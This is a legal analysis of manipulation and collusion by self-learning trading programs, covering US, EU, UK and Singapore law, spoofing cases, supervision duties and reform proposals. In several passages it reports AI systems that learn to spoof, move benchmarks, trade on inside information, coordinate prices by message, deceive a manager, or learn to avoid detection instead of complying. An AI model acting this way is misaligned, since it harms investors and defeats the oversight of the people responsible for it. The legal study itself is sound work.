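Suppose a regulator has order and training records showing that a firm's program learned to manipulate a price although nobody asked it to. Whether anyone has broken the law depends largely on where the program traded. Most American rules on manipulation require a guilty state of mind. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a firm can face an administrative penalty for trading that sent a misleading signal, whatever its staff intended, but a criminal conviction generally requires intent. American, EU and UK competition law requires some agreement or coordination between rivals, and two programs that learned separately may have had neither.

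### The state of mind that US law requires

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to shares and other securities, and the Commodity Exchange Act applies to futures and many other derivatives. Their main provisions on manipulation differ a good deal in what they require:

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(1) | Wash trades and matched orders | Purpose of creating a false appearance of active trading |
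| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that creates activity or moves a price | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b) | Manipulative or deceptive devices | Scienter, which usually includes recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing ban | Orders the trader means to cancel | Intent to cancel |
| Commodity Exchange Act, closing-period ban | Disorderly trading during the close | Intent or recklessness |
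| Commodity Exchange Act, wash-sale ban | Wash sales in futures | None in the text, but courts require intent |
| Commodity Exchange Act, price manipulation | Causing an artificial price | Intent to influence the price |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Fraud and manipulative devices | Intent or recklessness |

Spoofing is among the hardest of these to prove against the designer of a learning program. King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* advises that every American provision used against spoofing requires proof of an intent to cancel. Mondaq's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case* reports that the CFTC requires some degree of intent "beyond recklessness". A designer who carelessly trained a program that turned out to spoof has therefore not committed spoofing. A court also could not simply rely on the program's high estimate for cancelling to prove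 intent, because the ban applies to persons and a program is not a person.

Accidental self-trades fall outside the wash-trade provisions for a similar reason. Section 9(a)(1) covers only trades made for the purpose of feigning activity. The futures ban is more loosely worded. The Seventh Circuit pointed out in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) that it leaves "wash sale" undefined, whereas the spoofing ban defines spoofing. Courts have still required proof that the trader meant to avoid a genuine change in position, and an accidental match between two programs' orders does not prove that intent.

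The fund's program in the opening example bought shares to raise a closing price, so the Securities Exchange Act applies. Section 9(a)(2) is a poor fit because it requires a purpose of inducing others to trade, and the fund profits from the closing price itself without needing anyone else to buy. Section 10(b) is more promising. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, describes a test that some courts apply to open-market trades, under which the trader must have intended to affect the price artificially and had no legitimate economic reason for the trade. The program's purchase meets the second condition, since it loses $6 unless it moves the price, but the first still requires somebody to have intended that effect.

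Recklessness may not fill this gap. A person can be reckless about whether a statement is true, but a purchase at the market price involves no false statement, and under this test the buyer's purpose is what makes it manipulative. A court might accept that a fund was reckless about distorting the price, or might hold that open-market trades require more than recklessness. The same doubt applies to Rule 180.1, which the CFTC modelled on the SEC's rule under section 10(b).

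The answer would be clearer if the fund had traded futures. The closing-period ban, quoted in *Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets*, covers "intentional or reckless disregard for the orderly execution of transactions" at the close. Suppose a firm's contracts cover five times the usual volume in the closing period, and it trains a program to maximize total profit without checking what the program does in those minutes. A regulator would have a reasonable case for recklessness but a much weaker one for price manipulation. Bathaee cites a court that required a "conscious object" of influencing prices and refused to treat knowledge of a possible effect on them as enough.

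WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices* explains that a neighbouring provision, the ban on "violating bids or offers", imposes strict liability, so it requires no guilty mind. The ban covers trading at a worse price than the best one available. But an electronic order book automatically matches each order with the best available price, so a program trading there can hardly break this rule.

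### Misleading signals in the EU and the UK

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by its effects (EUR-Lex, 2024). Article 12 covers any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that secures a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". Neither definition mentions intent. A trader can avoid liability by proving both that the behaviour had legitimate reasons and that it conformed to an accepted market practice, one that a national regulator has formally recognised.

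The omission of intent looks deliberate, because other parts of the same article refer to a state of mind. Someone who spreads false information about a share, or supplies a false figure for a benchmark, commits manipulation only if they knew or ought to have known that it was false, a condition the lawmakers did not include for trades and orders.

Article 12 also lists specific examples that closely match the trades learning programs have made in simulations. One is buying or selling at the close in a way likely to mislead investors who act on closing prices. Another is placing or cancelling orders, including by "algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies", in a way likely to create a misleading signal. A third is taking a position in an instrument, voicing an opinion on it in the media, and profiting from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. The opinion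 need not be false, so a broker whose trading program learned to post cheerful comments about shares it owned, as Byrd's program could, might break the European rule.

A spoofer's order is a false signal because the trader will withdraw it before it fills. The demand is real in one sense, since anybody can trade against a bid for 5,000 shares while it stands in the book. Whether a human trader will withdraw the bid is a fact about intention, but an investigator can establish this for a program by running the finished version through many recorded order books and checking whether it ever lets a large bid fill. The European test could therefore apply to Byrd's spoofing learner without anyone deciding whether it had a mind.

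A rule based on effects can also reach too far. Accidental self-trades are common, and each one adds volume that outsiders may mistake for demand. Read literally, Article 12 might cover them, and accidental self-trading is not an accepted market practice. *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) softens this by providing that the warning signs in its annex do not necessarily amount to manipulation by themselves. Regulators still have to decide which misleading trades to pursue, and they will probably be more interested in the intentional ones.

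Criminal liability is narrower. The EU's criminal directive requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally" (Better Regulation, *Article 5 Market manipulation*, 2014). The directive also drops the words "or is likely to", so the trading must actually give a misleading signal. It sets only minimum rules, as the European Parliament explains in its summary, and a member state may also punish manipulation committed without intent.

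The UK kept the wording of Article 12 when it left the EU, so its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can also penalise a misleading signal without proving intent. The UK never took part in the criminal directive and has its own criminal offences, in the Financial Services Act 2012. The main one for trading requires that a person intended to create an impression about the market, but recklessness about whether that impression was false can be enough. A separate offence that protects benchmarks also requires an intended impression. A designer who did not know that a program was making these trades did not intend to create any impression.

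### A program built to work as a decoy

In the leading American case, the defendant had asked for the strategy that his programs carried out. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, hired a programmer to build two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and much larger ones on the other. A full cycle of selling and buying back took about two thirds of a second. In roughly ten weeks in 2011, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and fraud, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction. Cleary Gottlieb (2017) notes that he had also settled with the CFTC and the FCA.

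Much of the evidence of intent came from the programs' design. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted something that acted "like a decoy". The programs cancelled a large order after a short time (usually milliseconds), as soon as part of it filled, or once the small order had filled. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The court answered that an honest trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, whereas Coscia meant to cancel from the start. His three cancellation rules also depended on later events, but together they left a large order almost no chance of trading.

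The trading record supported the same conclusion. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders were filled, but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of those placed by other high-frequency traders.

A learned program could leave the same trading record. An investigator could also work out its cancellation rules by reading its table or, if it uses a neural network, by testing it in many situations. Those rules would sometimes clear the firm. For example, the market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model occasionally prefers her large order to fill, so the Seventh Circuit's description of spoof orders as "never intended to be filled at all" would not fit her.

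Where a learning program's rules match those in Coscia's programs, they are weaker evidence of intent than his were at trial, because he had ordered his. A learned rule shows what the program does, but not that anyone wanted it. When the CFTC asked Coscia why his programs cancelled large orders that were at risk of filling, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." This was a poor answer because he had commissioned the programming, but the designer of a learning program could truthfully say something similar.

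Coscia testified that he had watched the screen for a long time and noticed that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other. A Q-learning program finds the same pattern through its rewards. Coscia became a criminal because of the plan he formed afterwards, and a firm that discovers its program's pattern and decides to keep using it is also forming a plan.

Prosecutors can also charge spoofers with fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* (2025) describes an August 2025 decision in which the court rejected three former JPMorgan traders' argument that spoof orders were not a scheme to defraud. The option of a fraud charge does not make it easier to punish a trade that an algorithm learned to make, since fraud requires intent to defraud.

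### A price written for an empty order book

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract case rather than a manipulation case, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge matters when two programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, after a password change, its own market-making program lost access to outside prices, which led the exchange to close out two customers' positions automatically. It bought ether for them at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. The seller, the trading firm B2C2, received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

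B2C2's program had offered that price because a director, Maxime Boonen, had written it in as a fallback for times when the order book was nearly empty. Quoine cancelled the trades. It argued unsuccessfully that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known, or should have known, that such a mistake could occur. The majority examined Boonen's state of mind because the program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input and could not develop its own responses.

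The judges also had to decide when Boonen's knowledge counted. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the trial court had considered only what he knew when he wrote the software. The appeal court also counted what he learned up to the moment of the trade. Otherwise, a programmer could discover the problem later, leave the program running to profit from it, and still claim ignorance. Since "programmers are not expected to be prophets", the judges considered it enough for a programmer to have contemplated that kind of mistake and designed the program to exploit it, without foreseeing the exact mistake.

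A program that has finished learning meets only half of the court's definition. Once a firm switches off learning and random exploration, a Q-table gives the same order in the same situation every time. But the program developed those responses itself, using a reward function and a simulator, so nobody decided on any particular order. If the program keeps learning while it trades, it may give a different order in the same situation next month.

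Which period a court considers matters more for learned programs than it did for B2C2. A firm trains such a program after the code is written and before the program trades, so a court that considered only the time of writing would ignore everything the firm saw in training and testing. Under the appeal court's approach, a firm that noticed the fund's program buying before every simulated close would have relevant knowledge on the first day of live trading. An American or European court need not follow a Singaporean contract case, but its reasoning would apply easily to manipulation.

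### The argument that intent-based law fails

Bathaee imagines a neural network whose only goal is to maximise profit. It has access to market data and a Twitter account, and it learns to place and withdraw orders and to repost news articles before and after its trades. One company's shares crash, the program makes money, and investors sue its owner for fraud. The designer replies that the program's use of Twitter came as a complete surprise. Seven years later, Byrd came close to building this example in an experiment with a trading program that writes posts.

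Bathaee concludes that intent tests "become impossible to satisfy" for such programs. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, make a similar case about market-abuse law, which they see opaque learning programs as able to undermine. The argument has four steps:

1. The serious offences require a person to have intended the unlawful result.
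2. A program has no intent, so a court has to find it in the designer or the user.
3. When a learned program is opaque, its designer cannot foresee what it will do, and nobody can read the designer's aims from its code.
4. The court therefore finds no intent, and the trade goes unpunished.

The EU and UK administrative rules do not require an intended result, and neither does the American ban on reckless trading at the close, so the argument takes too narrow a view of the law. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime*, however, questions whether European law can deter manipulation when markets are spread across many countries and self-learning programs make it hard to tell who is liable.

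It is easier to accept that a program has no intent when the program is a Q-table than when it is a language model that writes down a plan to deceive its manager. But even if the language model did intend to deceive, it would not be a person whom a court could punish, so the court would still have to consider the people around it.

The claim about foresight doesn't distinguish predicting a particular trade from predicting a kind of trade. Nobody could have predicted that the fund's program would buy 400 shares on a particular afternoon, but the contract in its reward made that kind of trade predictable, as the outside holdings did for the Michigan learner. The Singapore court's point about prophets applies here, since foreseeing the kind of trade may be enough. This reply is weaker for a program scored only on trading profit, although published experiments now make it harder to believe that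 such trades came as a surprise there too.

However, a designer can foresee a trade without intending it. A designer who ignores an obvious danger may be reckless, which is enough for the closing-period ban and perhaps for section 10(b), but not for the spoofing ban. A designer who should have seen the danger but did not is only negligent, and none of the American provisions in the table covers negligence.

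Bathaee distinguishes "strong" black boxes, from which investigators can learn nothing even by experiment, from "weak" ones, for which they can roughly rank the information used. Investigators can usually experiment on trading programs more than this distinction suggests. For example, retraining a program while preventing other traders from reacting can reveal its strategy, even if nobody can read its network. But Bathaee is right that such tests don't directly show what the designer wanted.

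The most effective reply is that a firm may keep running the program after it finds out what the program is doing. Suppose a program begins to spoof in January, after retraining. In March, the firm's surveillance team explains the pattern to the head of trading, and she leaves the program running until June. The spoofing ban probably does not cover the orders from January to March. After that, however, she is, like Coscia, using a program that she knows will place large orders and cancel them.

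She might answer that she knew about the cancellations but wanted only the profit. Bathaee notes that in American civil law a person who is substantially certain of a result counts as intending it, even without wanting it. A criminal court may require more than that for spoofing, since the Seventh Circuit described the requirement as a "specific intent to cancel". But if the profit depends on the cancellations, a jury is unlikely to believe that she wanted only the profit.

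A firm could try to avoid this by never checking what its program does. Bathaee accepts that this may fail, because a user who suspects that a program is spoofing and does nothing to monitor or limit it may be wilfully blind. Wilful blindness requires the user to believe it highly probable that the program is spoofing and to deliberately avoid finding out. American courts treat it much like knowledge, so it could support even a charge that requires more than recklessness. A firm that ignored an alert and then switched off its surveillance would probably qualify, while a firm that never installed any might only have been careless.

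The replies therefore narrow the gap that Bathaee describes but do not close it. American manipulation law is hard to apply to the harm a program does before anybody notices, if the firm was careless but not reckless. That firm may have a duty to supervise, but breaching it is a different and usually lesser wrong than manipulation.

### Why parallel learning is not an agreement

In competition law, knowledge is much less of a substitute for intent. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids a "contract, combination… or conspiracy" that restrains trade. The EU's Article 101 forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between firms, and UK law has an almost identical rule. The EU's Court of Justice has described a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. This is looser than an agreement but still requires direct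 or indirect contact between the firms.

Rivals may lawfully watch each other and adapt. If one petrol station cuts its price and the station opposite follows, both are competing. If neither cuts its price because each expects the other to follow, drivers pay more, but each station has still made its own decision. The US Supreme Court has held that such parallel conduct is not unlawful by itself, even when the firms are aware of it. The reason is partly practical, since a court can order firms to stop meeting to discuss prices but can hardly order them to ignore what their rivals charge.

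This reason is weaker for programs, because a court could order a firm to hide past prices from its program or to make the program explore for longer. The court would need to know which order to give, however, because Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory could make over-pruning worse.

The simulated programs' behavior falls well short of a concerted practice. Two programs that have each wrongly learned to avoid large orders have had no contact with each other. Price-trigger strategies look more like cooperation, since each program reacts to price movements that the other caused. But those prices are visible to everyone in the market, and courts do not normally treat a public price as a message. In the 2023 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues describe the programs as "unaware" of collusion, which is nearly the opposite of knowing cooperation.

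Suppose one firm later discovers that its market-making program and a rival's are both keeping spreads wide, and it leaves its program unchanged because the profits are good. In a spoofing case, that decision would give the firm a guilty state of mind, but under competition law the firm has only become aware of parallel conduct, which is lawful.

Ordinary evidence of contact between the firms would change the result. Two firms that agreed to use the same program, or promised each other not to retrain, would have made an agreement however the program set its prices. Firms that bought from the same supplier on the understanding that its software would keep prices up could also be liable. The language-model sellers that discussed prices by message in the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues are a harder case. Their messages look like a cartel's, but a court would have to decide whether messages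 that no employee wrote or read count as communication between the firms. It would probably be reluctant to rule that they don't, since firms could then leave their price-fixing to programs.

The US Federal Trade Commission has a broader power to act against "unfair methods of competition", which does not expressly require an agreement. Courts have been reluctant to let it use this power against firms that merely priced in parallel.

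### Four learned trades

No court has yet decided a case about this kind of learned trade, so applying these rules involves some prediction. The table covers trades that nobody set out to make, and separates the period before anyone at the firm noticed them from the period after. The Europe column covers only administrative penalties.

| Learned trade | US, before anyone notices | US, if the firm knows and carries on | EU and UK |
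|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a benchmark | Possible violation, if the firm was reckless | Probable violation | Probable violation |
| Spoofing | No violation of the spoofing ban | Probable violation | Probable violation |
| Self-trading | No wash sale | Wash sale only if the firm wants the false activity | Possible violation, if the trades mislead |
| Keeping spreads wide or orders small | No unlawful agreement | Still no unlawful agreement | No unlawful agreement; manipulation doubtful |

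It remains doubtful that self-trading counts as manipulation in the United States, even after the firm finds out about it, because tolerating trades that only cost the firm fees does not suggest that it wants to fake activity. That intent would be much easier to infer if the firm's programs profited from how other traders reacted to the extra volume. FINRA's rule against patterns of self-trading applies in either case.

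A European regulator might argue that market makers that keep spreads wide are holding prices at an "abnormal or artificial level" under Article 12. But their quotes are genuine offers, and customers can see exactly what they will pay. The article also gives the example of firms that together dominate supply or demand, but it requires them to be "acting in collaboration", which is hard to show when they have no agreement.

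The European column mostly describes the firm's position. Article 12 also applies to people at the firm who "participate in the decision to carry out activities" on its behalf. A head of trading who leaves a spoofing program running has probably taken part in such a decision. It is much less clear that a designer has if she decided only how to score the program and when to stop training it.

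## Liability of designers, firms and brokers

A designer who only chose the reward and decided when to stop training is unlikely to face a manipulation case. American authorities have prosecuted a software designer over a customer's spoofing, but he had built a feature that the customer asked for, and even then a jury did not convict him. Firms and brokers are easier to hold liable, because several rules penalise them for failing to control trading programs, regardless of intent.

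### A programmer on trial

Jitesh Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, a small Illinois company that wrote trading software. In 2013 one of its customers, the London day trader Navinder Sarao, used its software to spoof futures on the S&P 500 share index. Thakkar placed none of the orders. In January 2018 the US Department of Justice charged him with conspiracy and spoofing, and the CFTC sued him and his company for aiding Sarao. The lawyer Stacie Hartman writes that until then the futures industry had not understood that people who do not trade might be liable for spoofing.

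The case concerned a feature called "Back-of-Book", which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) describes. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, orders at the same price wait in a queue, and increasing an order's size sends it to the back. Suppose Sarao had bid for 500 contracts and other traders then added bids for 100 at the same price. The program would cut his bid to 499 and then raise it back to 500, which would move it behind the new bids. If someone still traded against part of it, the program would cancel the rest. Sarao could therefore keep a large bid at or near the best price with little risk that it would fill.

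At the trial in 2019, prosecutors argued that Thakkar knew what the program was for and had agreed to help. According to Bloomberg Law, he answered that the software had legitimate uses, such as orders that trade as much as possible immediately and cancel the rest. That use seems to explain why the program cancelled orders automatically better than it explains why the program repeatedly moved them to the back of the queue.

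Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) recounts that the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy partway through the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between him and Sarao, who had testified for the prosecution. The jury deadlocked on the two remaining charges, with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal. The government chose not to retry him, and the court permanently dismissed those charges, according to FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of aiding spoofing scheme fails to secure summary judgment*. However, the judge had let the jury decide whether Thakkar aided the spoofing, so the case does not establish that designers are immune.

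The CFTC's civil case, which had a lower standard of proof, continued. *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* (Rosen, 2020) reported that the agency agreed in August 2020 to drop its claims against Thakkar himself. Only the company, Edge, settled. It gave up the $24,200 it had earned, paid a $48,400 penalty, and accepted a two-year ban on programming for traders in the markets that the CFTC regulates.

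In the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020), the agency's head of enforcement says the case establishes that companies can be liable for aiding spoofing in this way. That reading is generous, because Edge settled without admitting or denying the findings, and no court tested them.

The agreed findings also depend on what Edge knew. Its employees had watched Sarao demonstrate his strategy in a simulator, and their written specification recorded that he "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders. The designer of a learning program would not normally have a document like that. She might have test results showing the same behaviour, but only if she had tested for it.

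WatersTechnology's *The Jitesh Thakkar Case* warns that cases against developers will have a chilling effect on financial technology. The worry is reasonable for general-purpose tools, since any program that can place and cancel orders can be used to spoof. It is less reasonable where a customer has told the developer that he does not want his orders to fill.

### When there is no guilty trader to help

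To prove aiding, the authorities generally have to show that somebody else committed a violation and that the defendant knew about it, meant to help and did something that helped. Thakkar's trial was mostly about what he knew and meant. If a program learned the trade by itself, there may be no violation to aid. For example, if a vendor sells a hedge fund a learning program and nobody at the fund realises that it spoofs, nobody there intended to cancel the orders.

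The Commodity Exchange Act partly closes this gap by also covering a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a violation if he performed it himself. A vendor who knows that a program spoofs therefore risks liability by selling it to an unsuspecting customer. But the provision doesn't cover a vendor who doesn't know, even if a few hours of testing would have revealed the spoofing.

The vendor's position can change after the sale. Suppose the fund discovers the spoofing and keeps the program running. If it then asks the vendor to make the large bids fill less often, and the vendor does so knowing why, the vendor is in roughly the same position as Edge was. If the vendor only supplies a routine update and knows nothing about the fund's orders, it is hard to say that the vendor meant to help the fund spoof.

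When the designer and the trader work for the same firm, the authorities can hold the firm liable without proving that the two agreed on anything, because a firm is generally responsible for what its employees do as part of their jobs. But if the offence requires intent, somebody must still have had it. Suppose the designer sees in testing that the program cancels nearly every large bid, but assumes that another team will filter those orders out. The head of trading sees the profits but never looks at the orders. The firm as a whole has all the information, but neither person has the intent that the spoofing ban requires, and American courts have often been reluctant to establish intent by combining what different employees knew.

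Splitting up the work this way therefore gives a firm some protection against a charge of manipulation but much less against a charge of poor supervision, which it may even support.

### Duties to control a program

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. They must have controls reasonably designed to limit their financial exposure and ensure that they comply with regulatory requirements, and they must document these controls and review them at least once a year. A firm that fails to do so breaks the rule even if it has not manipulated the market.

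Two Sigma Securities, a trading firm affiliated with the hedge fund Two Sigma, settled a case about its trading controls in 2017. According to Nasdaq's *Notice of Acceptance of AWC* (2017), the firm had no specific controls or surveillance for spoofing between August 2012 and April 2014, and too little surveillance for trades that distort the closing price. It also had no control that counted its order cancellations to detect sudden bursts. Alerts about unusual trading had prompted the investigation, but Nasdaq did not accuse the firm of manipulation in the settlement. Two Sigma Securities neither admitted nor denied the findings.

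The firm paid FINRA and several exchanges a total of $65,000 for these and several other shortcomings. It paid another $25,000 over an incident in June 2015, when a limit on order size failed during a trading halt. An order to sell 11,111 shares, about 80 times the stock's average daily volume, reached the market, and Nasdaq cancelled 29 trades.

The settlement is a useful precedent for learned trades because nobody had to find out why the firm's programs traded as they did. The same approach would work equally well for a firm whose program had learned to spoof. But the settlement was $65,000 for twenty months, or $3,250 a month, which is probably less than proper surveillance would have cost. Byrd's unrestricted learner made nearly $65,000 in an average simulated day.

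Brokers have the same duty for their customers' orders. A hedge fund usually trades through a broker, and some brokers let clients' programs send orders almost directly to the exchange. FinanceFeeds' *FINRA and major Exchanges impose $6.5m fine on Credit Suisse Securities* reports that for four years the bank did not adequately monitor such clients for spoofing or wash sales.

FINRA found that the broker Lek Securities and its chief executive, Samuel Lek, had not only failed to supervise trading but had substantially assisted foreign traders who were manipulating American markets. Nikolova reports in *FINRA and major Exchanges fine Lek Securities* that the firm paid $900,000 and Lek was permanently banned from the industry.

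A broker is well placed to notice a customer's spoofing because it sees every order and cancellation the customer sends through it. Benchmark manipulation is harder for the broker to notice, because the customer may hold the contracts that profit from it elsewhere. If a fund sends its large bids through one broker and its real sales through another, neither broker sees the whole pattern. Brokers also cannot see the algorithm's reward function or training, so they can only respond to behaviour that has already reached the market.

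For futures, the CFTC's Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their partners, employees and agents diligently. The CFTC treats a failure to supervise as a violation even without proof that anyone manipulated a price. This duty covers the employees who train and monitor a trading program, although the program itself is not an employee. A firm that lets them put a program into the market without checking for spoofing could therefore be liable.

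The agency has had mixed success bringing this claim over missing spoofing controls. In 2017 it issued an order against Logista Advisors, an energy trading firm, for lacking controls to detect and deter spoofing. It later sued the firm, alleging its chief executive had spoofed oil and gas futures and that supervision was still inadequate. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* reports that the agency agreed to drop the case for good. The regulation also applies only to registered firms, and a firm that trades only its own money may not have to register.

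Under the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive and its detailed standards, a firm must test a trading algorithm in a separate environment before using it and check that it does not behave "in an unintended manner". The firm must introduce the algorithm cautiously, with limits on its orders and positions. It must also monitor the algorithm in real time, run automated surveillance for manipulation, and be able to cancel all of its orders immediately. The UK has kept similar rules.

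A designer who told a program only to make money may find it hard to say what behaviour she intended, since profitable spoofing also earns the reward. To be useful, the test needs a list of behaviours to look for, such as large bids that the program always withdraws before they fill. Replaying recorded order books is enough for this test, even though a program would probably not learn to spoof from them.

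Programs that keep learning are harder to test. The European rules require a firm to test again after a substantial change, but a program that updates its estimates after every trade is always slightly different from the version that passed. The firm could stop the updates between tests, which gives up some of the benefit of learning, or it could test every night and accept that new behavior might last for a day.

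### Heads of trading

In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named people responsible for particular parts of a financial firm. The FCA can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A senior manager can therefore be penalised even if nobody meant to manipulate the market, because the FCA can penalise a firm for a misleading signal without proving intent.

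Suppose a head of trading approves a market-making program that learns, after asking what its reward contains and reading the results of a test for spoofing, and arranges daily surveillance. If the program starts to spoof two months later and the firm stops it within a day, she has probably taken reasonable steps. Her defence would be much weaker if she had approved the program because it had made money in a simulator and had asked nothing else.

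The regime also requires firms to certify each year that more junior staff who approve, change or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job. These staff may include a designer, who is then answerable for her competence and conduct but not for every order the program places.

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Jonathan Hall (2024) said more bluntly that if an algorithm engages in harmful behaviour that breaks the rules, "the trading manager will be held responsible". Hall also said managers are responsible for any trouble caused when a program behaves differently from the simplified explanation they were given, because they chose a complex program over a simpler one.

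This is a good answer to managers who plead that nobody could have interpreted the network. It slightly overstates the law, though, because the FCA would still have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Hall was also giving personal views, and sits on a committee concerned with financial stability, while the FCA enforces the rules on manipulation.

In the speech, Hall suggests that a careful manager would test the program in a simulated market with other learning programs, train it to follow the regulator's rule book, repeat that training so that it does not forget the rules, and make sure a human can switch it off. A less dangerous option, which Hall understood to be current practice, is to use neural networks to find trading signals but simpler, more predictable programs to carry out the trades.

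Training on the rule book is more realistic for a language model than for a table of profit estimates, which cannot process text. But Onyame and colleagues found that ethical instructions often failed to stop teams of language-model agents from trading on inside information. Hall also recognises that a program might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to comply, as Byrd's guided traders may have done.

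### Proposals to replace the intent test

The simplest reform would make a firm liable for a manipulative trading pattern whether or not anyone intended it. This would bring American law closer to the European administrative rules. It would also remove the advantage a firm now gets from not knowing what its program does.

The usual objection to liability without intent is that it would deter honest market makers. Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 programs, ten of which manipulate the market. A test that catches 90 per cent of the manipulators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others will flag nine manipulators and about twenty honest programs. Where the law requires intent, the firms running the honest programs can defend themselves by explaining why they cancelled their orders. Without that requirement, the explanation may not help them, and some will quote wider spreads or leave the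 market.

Europe's experience suggests that this danger is manageable. The Market Abuse Regulation has applied since 2016, and European exchanges still have market makers. But part of the reason may be that regulators rarely enforce it against trading that looks innocent, and firms cannot be sure that this restraint will last.

A second objection is that it is unfair to punish a firm for something it could not have foreseen. Hall's remark about choosing a complex program is a partial reply, because a firm that cannot predict what its program will do can still restrict the program's actions or use a simpler one. A milder rule would make the firm hand back its profits without paying a penalty. That seems fair to an honest firm, but gives it little reason to look for problems. If regulators catch one case in four, a firm that only repays what it gained keeps three quarters of the money on average.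 Edge had to pay three times what it had earned. At that rate, an offence loses money on average only if the chance of being caught is above one in three.

*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* proposes a new legal definition of manipulation that emphasises harm to the market. Such a definition would probably make more difference in the United States, because the EU's definition of manipulative trades already leaves out intent. The paper also proposes new liability rules, more power for ESMA, and rewards for private "bounty-hunters" who help to enforce the law.

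An advantage of basing liability on harm is that the harm is the same whether a person or a program caused it. For the same reason, harm alone cannot distinguish manipulation from ordinary trading. In the earlier benchmark example, the holders of the opposite contracts would have lost the same $500 if a bank had bought the shares to hedge a risk. Under a law based on harm, the bank would be liable too, unless a court considered why it bought the shares, which would make intent part of the test again.

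A liability test based on harm could cover trading programs that keep spreads wide without any agreement, such as the self-learning dealers simulated by Colliard and colleagues. But those dealers could comply only by charging a competitive price, which somebody would have to calculate. The researchers can calculate it in their simulation because they wrote the rules. A regulator would have to estimate it for thousands of securities, and an estimate that was too low would force dealers to trade at a loss.

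Using supervision claims more widely would require the least new law. A regulator could use documents to check whether the firm tested its program, monitored its orders and acted on warnings. This is close to a negligence standard, so it covers careless firms that American manipulation law has trouble reaching. A firm that took reasonable care would not be liable, even if its program did something unforeseeable.

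Its weakness is that "reasonable" tends to mean what similar firms already do. If no firm checks whether its learning programs spoof, a firm that fails to check is not obviously careless. Regulators could fix this by specifying which tests firms must run. Penalties would also have to rise well above what Two Sigma Securities paid, or firms may treat them as a cost of doing business.

All of these proposals assume that some form of liability can work. Yadav, in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that the three familiar standards, intent, negligence and strict liability, all fail in algorithmic markets. When liability fails, trades go unpunished, and investors who cannot rely on the law have to protect themselves and will put less money into the market.

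Each standard could fail with learning programs. Intent may be absent. To find negligence, a court must know what a careful designer would have done, in a field where methods change every year. Liability without fault avoids both questions, but someone must still trace a loss to a particular program. That could be difficult, because thousands of investors may each have lost a few cents to several programs at once.

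Yadav's argument about negligence seems weaker than it once was. Researchers have since published experiments in which programs learned to move benchmarks and to spoof, and testing for this behaviour is not very difficult, so a court could reasonably expect a firm to have done it. The argument about tracing losses still applies in full, which is a reason to prefer regulatory penalties to lawsuits by individual investors.

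### Making the trade unprofitable

A learning program will not keep making a trade that lowers its score, so a firm or an exchange can try to make unlawful-looking trades unprofitable. The obvious way to discourage benchmark manipulation is to leave outside holdings out of the score, but a bank that uses the program for hedging cannot do this. The bank could instead value its contracts at a benchmark recalculated without the program's own trades.

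In the benchmark example, the others traded 900 shares at $100. If the benchmark excluded the learner's own purchases, the learner that paid $101 for 100 shares would gain nothing on its contracts and lose $100 on the shares, so it would learn to stop. This remedy is only partial. If the learner's buying pushes the price of 300 of the others' shares up to $100.50, the recalculated benchmark still rises by about 17 cents. On an exposure of 5,000 units, that is worth $833, so the score for the whole trade is $733 after the $100 loss on the shares. The firm would also need to estimate this indirect effect, or limit how much the program can buy while the benchmark is being set.

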